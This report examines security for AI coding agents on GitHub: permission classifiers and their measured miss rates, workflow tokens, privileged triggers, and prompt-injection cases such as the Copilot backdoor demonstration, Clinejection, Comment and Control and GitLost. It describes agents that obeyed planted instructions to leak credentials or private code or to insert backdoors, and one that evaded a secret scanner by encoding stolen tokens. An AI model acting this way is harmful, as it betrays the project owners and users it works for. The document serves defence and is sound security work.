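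In newer modes, a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and interactive sessions now start in it by default on every plan. The harness still applies the permission rules first, but it ignores very broad allow rules. Reads and most edits inside the project then go ahead, while a second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

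The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools returned. If a planted error report persuades the agent to send a password file to an outside server, the classifier judges that request without seeing the report. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't use them to persuade the classifier. A separate check scans tool output and adds a warning if it looks like an injection. An injection could still reach the classifier through CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic lists among the classifier's inputs and which can come from the repository.

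Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The sandbox stays the same, and a second agent decides whether to approve requests to cross its boundary. This reviewer does receive tool output and can look things up for itself. That should help it check a claim such as "this is only a test server", but it also exposes the reviewer to the attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

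### Error rates, and what each was measured on

A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Both companies have published figures on these errors, but the figures are based on very different material.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 requests with clear goals but a deliberately vague permitted scope.

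| Reviewer and test material | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | 17% | – |
| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode: the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode: vague requests from Ji and colleagues, only actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
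| Auto-review: synthetic actions beyond what the user had asked for | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review: real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | – | 0.9% |

The 17% figure matters because it comes from real mistakes by an agent, but it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high. OpenAI's 0.9% only approximates a false-positive rate, because OpenAI counted every request that a person approved as harmless, and people approve some that aren't. Its 0.7% covers injections aimed at running hostile code or sending data out. With deletion and tampering included, Auto-review missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of those cases too minor to block.

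Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their 70.3% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Their most useful finding is that more than a third of the changes agents made never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Counting those edits, 81.0% of the dangerous actions got through. Anthropic has changed auto mode since that test in April, but most edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

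For prompt injection, the classifier's contribution is hard to separate from the model's own resistance. No attack on auto mode succeeded in the August test, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the permission checks off, so the models evidently resisted nearly all attacks on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed a larger gap, with 19.03% of attempts succeeding under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on.

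### Interruption against missed harm

Auto mode's classifier has two stages, and the second reduces interruptions but lets more overreaching actions through. The first stage is quick and flags calls readily. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions. The second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

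Anthropic accepted that trade-off, which was probably right for ordinary work. Users who are interrupted hundreds of times in a harmless session would soon switch to bypass mode, where nothing reviews their commands. Sending the refusal back to the agent also makes a wrongful block less disruptive, since the agent can often find another way to do the job. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

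If an agent can change a production database, one harmful action that goes uncaught may do more harm than a year of interruptions. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Who may set the rules

A repository can include its own permission settings, so a team can share them, but a stranger can also publish a project whose settings allow dangerous commands. Claude Code therefore applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a workspace-trust prompt, which lists what the project would permit. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. A project's settings also can't put a session into auto or bypass mode.

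The trust prompt never appears in non-interactive runs. Claude Code then ignores the project's allow rules, but other parts of the project's configuration, such as hooks, may still start programs. Anthropic advises users to decide what a repository may run before they start an unattended session on code they didn't write.

Companies can use managed settings, which an administrator installs and which override the developer's and the project's settings. An administrator can forbid bypass mode or auto mode, or make the company's permission rules the only ones that apply. OpenAI similarly lets a company set the policy that Auto-review follows. Managed settings also prevent a type of Claude Code add-on, called a mod, from approving an action that a deny rule refuses, which a mod can do on a personal account without them. But a managed rule still matches only the text of a command, so a company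 that must keep agents away from certain files or servers also needs a sandbox.

### Is human approval worth keeping?

The best reason to keep the user involved is that they know what they meant. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history, and the user could quickly clarify that if asked.

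Critics answer that this describes an attentive user, and that a typical user's approval gives false comfort. A company may count the approval step as a safeguard even though it stopped about one dangerous command in seven in Anthropic's test. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

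Defenders of human approval can instead blame the prompts, most of which show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People do better with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Those asked to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task. However, the sessions had only 18 actions, seven of them overreaching, so participants had little time to get bored and many chances to notice overreach.

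Yan's participants weren't more careful when they were asked less often. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants in that group stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote rules in advance and stopped only about 40%, mostly because they had set the rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when prompted. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulations that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain, although its model of fatigue rests on assumptions.

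On this evidence, a model is the better reviewer for the many routine commands, and people should keep the few decisions that depend on what they intended, such as a change to the live shop. Neither can review a new package well, because its name doesn't show what its code will do. The outcome for packages depends more on the sandbox and on which credentials the code can find when it runs.

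## Tokens, secrets and rights over the repository

A hijacked agent or a hostile package that runs during the shop's tests can use any credential it finds on the machine. The worst outcome depends on what that credential permits, regardless of how the model behaves. Either one could damage every repository in the company if it found a token with write access to all of them, but it couldn't merge a change with a token that can only read one repository.

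### What each right allows

GitHub divides rights over a repository into separate permissions, and a job's definition can limit the workflow token to the ones it needs.

| Right | Use for the crash-fixing agent | Worst case if an attacker controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Finding the cause of the crash | Copying private code |
| Comment | Explaining the diagnosis | Posting private data or misleading a reviewer |
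| Push a branch | Submitting the fix | Submitting a fix with a hidden flaw |
| Approve a pull request | None | Meeting a review requirement meant for a person |
| Merge | None | Putting hostile code into the shop |
| Start other jobs | Rerunning the tests | Starting a job that holds stronger credentials |
| Publish a release | None | Sending hostile code to everyone who updates |

Projects can also set branch protection, rules that a change must satisfy before it reaches a branch. A common rule for the main branch requires passing tests and one approval. Under this rule, an agent that can push to side branches still can't change the main branch by itself.

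Removing an agent's right to merge doesn't make its reviews trustworthy. Isbarov and colleagues tested review agents that could only advise, and all four attacks on the agents' judgement produced a misleading review. An attacker may not need the agent to have merge rights if a busy maintainer merges whatever it recommends.

GitHub creates a new token for each workflow run. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* describes this token as short-lived and limited to one repository. The token's default permissions became read-only in 2023. SonarSource, a maker of code-checking tools, still advises special care with older organisations and repositories, where the token may have wider rights. Excess rights contributed to GitLost and Clinejection, two attacks in which text from strangers redirected agents on GitHub.

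### How GitHub treats outside contributions

When a stranger opens a pull request from a fork, the project usually wants to test the change. But the change may include new test code, or even a new workflow file, which defines the job that runs the tests. GitHub's safeguards depend on which event triggers the job.

The ordinary trigger, pull_request, runs the workflow file from the proposed change, so an outsider can rewrite that file. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a pull_request job from a fork therefore gets a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets. GitHub may also require a maintainer to approve the job before it runs, mainly to stop strangers from using GitHub's computers for their own purposes.

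The privileged trigger, pull_request_target, responds to the same events but takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. Outsiders can't edit that file, so GitHub gives the job the project's own token and access to its secrets. This is reasonable for a script that adds a label to each new pull request. It becomes dangerous if the job also fetches and runs the contributor's code, for example to test it against a private package registry, because the code then has the same access as the job. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub says it has caused multiple supply-chain compromises, in which attackers reach a project's users through its software.

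Projects that want an agent to review outside contributions have a strong reason to choose the privileged trigger. The agent needs credentials to call its model, and Anthropic tells users of its GitHub integration to store the API key or subscription token as a repository secret. Under the ordinary trigger, a job for a fork can't read that secret and can't post a review with its read-only token. To test Google's published Gemini workflow, Isbarov and colleagues had to switch it to the privileged trigger so that it would have its key when reviewing forks.

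### What changes when the job contains an agent

GitHub's rule for the privileged trigger is to inspect a contributor's code as data and never execute it. An ordinary labelling script can follow this rule, but an agent may act on what it reads, so a sentence in the pull request may lead the agent to run a command with the project's token even if the job never runs the contributor's code.

By default, GitHub's standard checkout step, which copies the repository onto the CI runner, saves the workflow token on disk so that later Git commands can use it. An agent with a command line can read it there, even if the harness never puts the token in the prompt. Maintainers can turn this storage off with one setting, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend doing so for every repository, with or without an agent.

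An older design splits the work between two jobs. In the version GitHub Security Lab described, the first job builds the contributor's code with a read-only token and no secrets, and saves its results as files. The `workflow_run` trigger then starts a second job, which posts a comment based on those files. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* warns that the second job can have secrets and write permissions even if the first had neither.

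This works well when the second job is a simple script that posts a test result. If it contains an agent, the problem returns, because the files still come from a stranger and the agent has the stronger token. It is safer to run the agent in the job with the weaker token and let ordinary software make the changes. GitHub's Agentic Workflows do roughly this, with read-only defaults for the agent and separate write jobs, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports.

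### GitHub's recent restrictions

GitHub has tightened the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger in three steps. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 2025 the trigger would always use the workflow file from the default branch. Until then, an attacker could open a pull request against a neglected branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the project had fixed elsewhere.

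The second change came in June, when GitHub (2026) made its checkout step refuse a fork's code in privileged jobs unless the project opts out. This blocks the most common kind of pwn request. It doesn't cover code that a job fetches in other ways, or jobs started by comments. It also can't stop an agent from reading a hostile pull request description, since the agent can read that without checking out any code.

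In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub announced the last and broadest step, which is to block the trigger by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026, a month later than first planned. A project can allow it again for particular workflow files, and private repositories are exempt.

This should protect many projects that set up a risky workflow years ago and forgot about it. It may do less for projects that use agents to review outside contributions, because they have a good reason to allow the trigger again. The default block also doesn't affect jobs that start when somebody comments, because they use a different trigger. For such cases, GitHub (2026) also lets organisations set a central policy on which people and events can start jobs.

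### Keeping the real credential off the agent's machine

Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token behind its Git proxy, so a thief can't steal it from the virtual machine. When the shop's agent pushes its fix, the Git program in the virtual machine sends the proxy only a limited credential that Anthropic built for this purpose.

The proxy verifies this credential, the repository and the branch before it attaches the real token and forwards the request. For environments it hosts, Anthropic says it keeps the real credentials encrypted on its own servers.

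A hostile package that steals the limited credential should gain little, because the proxy still applies the same checks to every push. A hijacked agent can push a bad fix to its own branch, but it can't use the developer's token to change the company's other projects.

NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a different arrangement, in which the user gives the agent a working GitHub token. The sandbox's default policy allows only reads from GitHub, so its proxy blocks a push before it reaches GitHub. But the real token is inside the sandbox, and if it leaks, an attacker can use it from another computer, where the proxy can't block requests.

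Anthropic's proxy doesn't protect other kinds of credential. If the shop's tests need a database password, a user might put it in the cloud environment's settings. Anthropic warns that any command in the session, and anyone else who uses the environment, can read those values. It has no dedicated store for secrets in these environments and advises users not to put credentials there. A separate test database with invented customers would avoid much of the risk, though some production errors occur only with real data.

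### Who can give a cloud agent work

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has the most detailed published limits among the products considered here. Only people with write access to a repository can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else, so outsiders on a public project can't give it instructions directly.

Strangers' text can still reach Copilot, because a maintainer can assign it an issue that a stranger wrote, which the agent then reads as part of its task. GitHub tries to strip hidden text from such issues so that the maintainer sees everything the agent will see. The protection depends on how carefully the maintainer reads a long bug report before assigning it.

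Copilot can also start without a person assigning each task. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced automations, which run on a schedule or when something happens in a repository. In August, GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added comments as a trigger and suggested using these automations to investigate stack traces and error logs. That use is very close to the shop's crash-fixing job.

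GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that automations work only in private and internal repositories and ignore events from people without write access unless the automation's creator allows those events. The creator also chooses which tools the agent gets, so an automation that only sorts issues doesn't need the right to push code.

That check looks at the account behind an event, so if a monitoring service files issues through an account with write access, a stranger's error message could pass. Even a repository's administrators can't see automations that other people have created. They can see the sessions that an automation starts, but by then the agent is already running.

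Teams that run their own review agents can set similar limits. OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for it in a comment, so an outside attacker can't start the agent alone. Its token can read code and write to pull requests but can't push code. A maintainer may still ask for a review of a hostile pull request, but the attacker would gain no right to change the code.

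Anthropic's GitHub integration has a setting that lets named people without write access start the agent. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports a researcher's finding that misusing this setting could let attackers steal GitHub tokens and gain further privileges by chaining jobs. A project that wants an agent to answer all visitors has to accept their text, but it can at least keep the agent's token read-only.

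### What happens to the agent's changes

Copilot can push to only one branch, normally a new one for the task, or the existing pull request's branch if someone calls the agent there. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either. Otherwise, a developer on a project that requires a colleague's approval could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone.

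By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and doesn't run CI jobs on its code until someone with write access approves them, because those jobs may have access to secrets that Copilot lacks. GitHub tells reviewers to look especially closely at changes to workflow files.

The wait is a nuisance because the agent can't learn from those jobs whether its fix works until a person clicks a button. Administrators have been able to remove the wait since March, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. The shop could reasonably remove it if its test jobs have read-only tokens and no secrets. If the same jobs can deploy the website, removing the wait lets code that nobody has read run with permission to change the live shop.

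Administrators can now give part of the review to a model as well. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approvals can count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If it is on and a project requires one approval, a person could merge a change that only a model has reviewed. This may be fine for documentation, but it is a poor choice for the code that decides who can view an order.

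### How far a token reaches and how long it lasts

Suppose the shop's agent has a workflow token that can write to one repository, and a planted instruction makes it post the token in a public comment. An attacker has to use the token before the job ends, and can't reach the company's payment system with it if that system's code is in a different repository. But if the token can push to an unprotected main branch, the attacker's program could add hostile code within seconds, and the code would stay there after the token expired.

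If a token covers the whole organisation, a thief can do serious harm even with brief access to it. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes two kinds of token for the company's cloud agent. For ordinary coding work, the agent uses a token that allows only what both the user and Mistral's app have the right to do. The second kind, for actions by the app itself, covers every repository in the installation. If a company installs such an app on all its repositories with read access, a thief with the second kind of token could copy all the company's private code, perhaps within minutes.

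An attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, shows how much damage a powerful, long-lived credential can do. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how, in February, attackers found a workflow that used the privileged trigger and ran outsiders' code. They stole a token with extensive rights from a service account, which is an account meant for software. The project then replaced its credentials, but not completely.

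On 19 March the attackers overwrote most of the version tags of two related packages that other projects use in their CI jobs. A version tag is a name that points to a released version, and rules that protect only the main branch don't cover it. Any project that referred to the packages by tag ran the attackers' code the next time its job started. That code collected more secrets, and the attack spread to other software, including LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models. Researchers later estimated the attack had exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials.

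The original flaw was an ordinary pwn request and didn't require a coding agent. An agent with the same token could cause the same damage if a planted instruction redirected it. If the vulnerable job had held only a workflow token, the attackers could still have harmed Trivy's own repository if that token had write access. But the token would have expired weeks before 19 March, and it couldn't have changed the other two packages.

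Some jobs need access to outside services, such as a cloud provider. A project can let these jobs request a short-lived identity token instead of storing a permanent key. The provider accepts the token as proof of where the request comes from. GitHub controls these token requests with a separate permission that gives no right to change the repository. A hijacked agent in a job with this permission could also request a token, so the shop should give the permission to the job that deploys the website but not to the one that reads crash reports.

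## Instructions planted in issues, pull requests and comments

Attacks on agents that read GitHub issues, pull requests and comments follow a common pattern. An outsider posts text on GitHub, and either an event there or a maintainer starts the agent. The harness puts the outsider's text into the model's context. If the model follows instructions in that text, the agent acts with its own permissions, which are usually much broader than the outsider's.

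Some jobs paste an issue's title and description into the prompt, while in others the agent fetches the issue with a tool. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security company Aikido, found that fetching is hardly safer. In tests of jobs that let any GitHub user start Claude Code, Aikido could almost always extract a privileged token, even when the agent had fetched the hostile text itself.

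### Who starts the agent

When a job starts automatically for every new issue, an attacker can trigger it at any time, and nobody at the project has to act. If one attempt fails, the attacker can open another issue with different wording.

When a maintainer has to assign the issue to the agent, the maintainer reads it before the model does, and probably wouldn't assign one that openly ordered the agent to hand over passwords. But this safeguard works only if the maintainer sees the same text as the model, and researchers have at least twice got text to Copilot that the maintainer couldn't see.

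By default, according to Daelman, Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub integrations run automatic jobs only if the person who triggered them has write access to the repository. A project can turn this check off, and one that wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public has a reason to do so, because hardly anyone who reports bugs has write access.

### A backdoor inside a requested feature

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a GitHub issue could lead Copilot to propose a change with a backdoor in it. The company's *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes a small web application built as a target, and an issue asking for Spanish and French versions of it. The issue also contained instructions that weren't visible on GitHub's page but reached the model because GitHub's filter for hidden text missed them.

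The researchers, playing the maintainer, assigned the issue to Copilot, which opened a pull request containing the translations and the backdoor. The backdoor was in a part of the change that programmers seldom check. If a maintainer merged the change and deployed it, the attacker could run commands on the server.

Copilot could edit code, run commands behind a network allowlist and open a pull request. It couldn't merge its own work, but a maintainer who wanted the translations might well merge it. The allowlist let Copilot download the attacker's script because the script was stored on GitHub, an approved destination.

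Trail of Bits ran this demonstration on its own repository, and it harmed nobody. The company gave no success rate and reported no response or fix from GitHub. It left the issue and the pull request online so that readers could judge whether they would have noticed the backdoor. The attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions and the reviewer misses the backdoor. If the project requires a colleague's approval, a second person would have to miss it too.

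### From a bug report to an unauthorised release

Aikido's research covered jobs that automatically triage new issues. Google's repository for Gemini CLI had such a job, and its agent could read an API key, a cloud access token and a GitHub token. Google had limited the agent to a handful of commands, but one of them could edit issues, which was enough to publish the credentials in an issue's text. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it.

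Later that month, the company behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a triage job to its own repository. Every new issue started Claude, which could run shell commands, and the company had turned off the check on who could start it. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), describes how an attacker could use the title of an issue to get the credentials for publishing Cline.

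The triage job's token could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. The only secret the agent could directly access was an Anthropic API key. These limits were sensible, but an attacker could get around them through the GitHub Actions cache. Jobs on a repository's default branch share this cache so they don't have to download the same packages every time. Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from it and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who could run code in the triage job could plant malicious files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them. Cline used the nightly credentials for test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases.

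Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted text in every attempt. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a second mistake. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token kept working. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from somebody who claimed to have valid credentials, and passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

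On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. It matched the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's computer. It stayed available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

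This attack reached real users, but the harm was mild. Cline found no other unauthorised release and no theft of user data. The harm could have been far worse, because until 9 February the release job also held the credentials for Cline's editor extension. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

The attacker probably got in through a planted instruction, but neither Cline nor Khan identifies an issue that the attacker used. Cline describes the triage job as the way in. Khan calls it the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the attacker took it. Khan also found that the nightly job failed in odd ways between 31 January and 3 February, before the public disclosure, which is consistent with a tampered cache.

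Cline fixed each part of the chain. It removed its AI triage jobs and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced the long-lived npm token with short-lived identity tokens, and staff must now check that revoked credentials no longer work. Cline concludes that giving a model a shell in a job that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

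### Credentials from three vendors' agents

Cline had turned off a safeguard that Anthropic supplied, but the security researcher Aonan Guan showed in April 2026 that the vendors' own designs could leak credentials too. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents, two of them carried out with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for flaws, pasted each pull request's title into its prompt. Anthropic had not limited which tools the agent could use, and the agent's process held both the Anthropic API key and the workflow token. A hostile title led the agent to collect both and publish them in its review as if they were a security finding. In another attack that needed no action from a maintainer, hostile text in an issue and its comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its own API key publicly.

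Copilot had more protection. GitHub removes credentials from the environment in which the agent runs commands, scans the agent's changes for secrets before they leave, and restricts network traffic to an allowlist. Guan got past all three measures. GitHub hadn't removed credentials from other programs on the same machine, so the agent read them there. It then saved them in a form that the scanner didn't recognise and added the file to its pull request. The allowlist didn't stop this because it permits traffic to GitHub.

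As in Trail of Bits' demonstration, a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot and couldn't see the hostile instructions in it. Guan published eight months after Trail of Bits, so GitHub's removal of hidden text had evidently not solved the problem.

These were demonstrations, and Guan reports no theft by anyone else. The attack on Anthropic's tool is harder for an outsider, because a job started by a pull request from a fork gets no secrets unless the project uses the privileged trigger. Jobs started by issues don't have this protection, as Cline's triage job showed.

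All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards ranging from $100 at Anthropic to $1,337 at Google. Their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 for severity, then blocked the one command Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. It also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out there is another way to get the same result, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of listing forbidden ones.

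Guan explained in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google changed the wording of its agent's standing instructions without changing the agent's tools. This is the weakest of the fixes, because it relies on the model not being fooled by the attack. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, but reopened it after Guan used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub paid $500 and described the problem as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to reduce.

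*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier for a known flaw that security tools use to warn the people affected. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version. Pinning to an exact version is normally good practice, and it would have protected projects from the altered version tags in the Trivy attack. But a pinned project stays on the vulnerable version until somebody tells its maintainers to update.

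### Private code in a public comment

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which became available in February 2026, let a team describe an automated job in plain language for an agent to carry out. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) reported in July that such a workflow could publish the contents of a private repository. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells protection for agents.

Assigning an issue started the workflow. In Noma's test an automation assigned the issue, so no person had to read it first. The agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and could reply in a comment. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from one private and one public repository and posted both in a public comment.

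GitHub had guardrails against this, and the model refused the original planted instruction, but it complied after a small change in phrasing. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports Noma's explanation that the model had treated the instruction as part of its existing task. A refusal that depends on phrasing is weak protection for private code, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

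Noma demonstrated this on its own repositories, and the private file belonged to a test project. Expert Insights fairly calls the agent misconfigured, since an ordinary workflow token covers one repository and somebody must have given this workflow a wider credential. But a company could easily do the same so that its agent can look up related code. The shop's crash-fixing agent might need this if the code for the checkout page and the code for payments were in different repositories. Levi said in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that the danger is giving such broad access to an agent that also reads text from a public repository and can publish its replies.

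GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) accepts that agents in automated jobs "must consume untrusted inputs", and GitHub uses separate jobs to make an agent's changes. That separation can't prevent this leak by itself, because the workflow was supposed to post a comment. Something would also have to check what the comment contained.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had neither added the note nor fixed the flaw in code when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the disclosure. The documentation describes two settings that limit this kind of attack. One restricts which repositories an agent can read, but allows all of them by default. The other hides content below a chosen level of trust. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives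 the example of a daily triage job that sees only approved content from a single repository. A workflow that answers questions from the public would have to loosen the second setting, so it depends more on the first.

More than a year earlier, in May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs had exploited the same combination of broad access and public text. They planted instructions in a public issue that made an agent leak private data through GitHub's official MCP server. That agent was working for a person and had that person's access. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* called the attack an example of the lethal trifecta, because the server could read private repositories, read strangers' issues and open pull requests. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advised users to limit an agent to the repositories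 it needs, a restriction that would also have prevented GitLost.

Manifold Security found a similar weakness in July 2026 in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, another service that hosts code. Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which hidden text in a pull request led a reviewer's agent to leak data from projects it should never have accessed. Microsoft had already built a guardrail against injected text, but one of the server's tools returned pull request descriptions without applying it, according to GajShield's *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026).

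### What would have stopped each attack

All of these attacks needed the model to mistake a stranger's text for an order. They differ in what else had to go wrong.

| Case | What started the agent | What else had to go wrong | One restriction that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot backdoor (demonstration) | A maintainer | A reviewer misses the backdoor | Giving Copilot only text that a maintainer wrote |
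| Clinejection (real release, probably by this route) | Any new issue | The release job trusted a shared cache, and a stolen token stayed valid | No shell for the triage agent |
| Comment and Control (demonstration) | A pull request or issue; for Copilot, a maintainer | The agent's tools could reach credentials | Keeping credentials where the agent's tools can't read them |
| GitLost (demonstration) | An automation that assigned the issue | The agent's credential covered private repositories | Read access to one repository only |

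Of these attacks, Clinejection relied most on ordinary security flaws. The shared cache would have been as dangerous if an attacker had entered the triage job another way, and the unauthorised release would not have happened if Cline had revoked the right token. Copilot's incomplete credential filter was also an ordinary flaw. GitLost worked without a software bug because the credential gave broad access and the model followed the planted instructions.

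Sorting issues doesn't require a shell, so Cline could have removed the agent's shell access without losing much. Restoring the default check on users would also have kept strangers out, but it would have stopped the agent from answering most people who report bugs.

Limiting an agent's commands isn't always enough, as Google's triage job showed in December 2025. The agent had only a few commands, but it could read secrets and edit a public issue. Moving the credentials out of reach is therefore the better remedy for the agents that Guan attacked. This takes more work, because the harness needs an API key to call the model. The harness can keep the key in a separate process or on another machine, much as Claude Code on the web does with the user's GitHub token.

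Vendors often describe such cases as user mistakes. That is largely true of Cline, which had turned off a default check and given a public-facing agent shell access. It is less convincing for Comment and Control, because Anthropic itself had released a review tool that could run any command, and Copilot's users did not design its credential filter.

Restricting permissions helps least against the Copilot backdoor, because proposing code is the agent's job. A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. That rule would have denied Cline's agent a shell and Noma's agent access to private code, but Copilot could still have opened a pull request, since any stranger can. Blocking downloads from unknown GitHub accounts would have stopped Trail of Bits' version of the attack. But Trail of Bits used a downloaded script mainly to simplify the model's task, and an attacker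 could try to have the model write the backdoor itself.

A maintainer can avoid the hidden text by typing the request into a new issue. GitHub's MCP server has a lockdown mode that automates this precaution. According to GitHub, the mode limits what the agent sees in public repositories to content from people who can push to the repository. This also hides from the agent every genuine bug report by people without push access, so someone on the project has to rewrite the reports of bugs worth fixing.

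## Instructions planted in repository files

Teams use instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md to tell a coding agent how to run the tests, what code style to use and which folders to leave alone. These files are useful only if the agent obeys them, whereas an issue or a pull request description is just material for it to read. An attacker who can get an instruction file in front of the agent therefore has a better chance of steering it than one who can only write an issue.

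### How a stranger's file gains the owner's authority

The harness loads instruction files before the model starts the task. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

This trust is reasonable on the main branch, because someone with write access wrote or merged the file. The shop's crash-fixing agent starts from the main branch, so a stranger can change its guidance only by persuading a maintainer to merge a bad file.

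An agent that reviews pull requests is more exposed, because the CI runner checks out a copy of the project with the proposed change merged in. If an outsider's change includes a CLAUDE.md, the harness loads the file as the owner's guidance, even though nobody at the project has accepted it and its author has no right to push to the repository.

A model can learn to distrust a pull request description because the harness presents it as somebody else's text, but it has much less basis for distrusting a file presented as the owner's. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat instruction files as a separate problem, because the model can refuse a planted request but the harness determines which files count as guidance. Training models to be more suspicious of pull request text doesn't change which files the harness presents that way.

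### Attacks on real GitHub jobs

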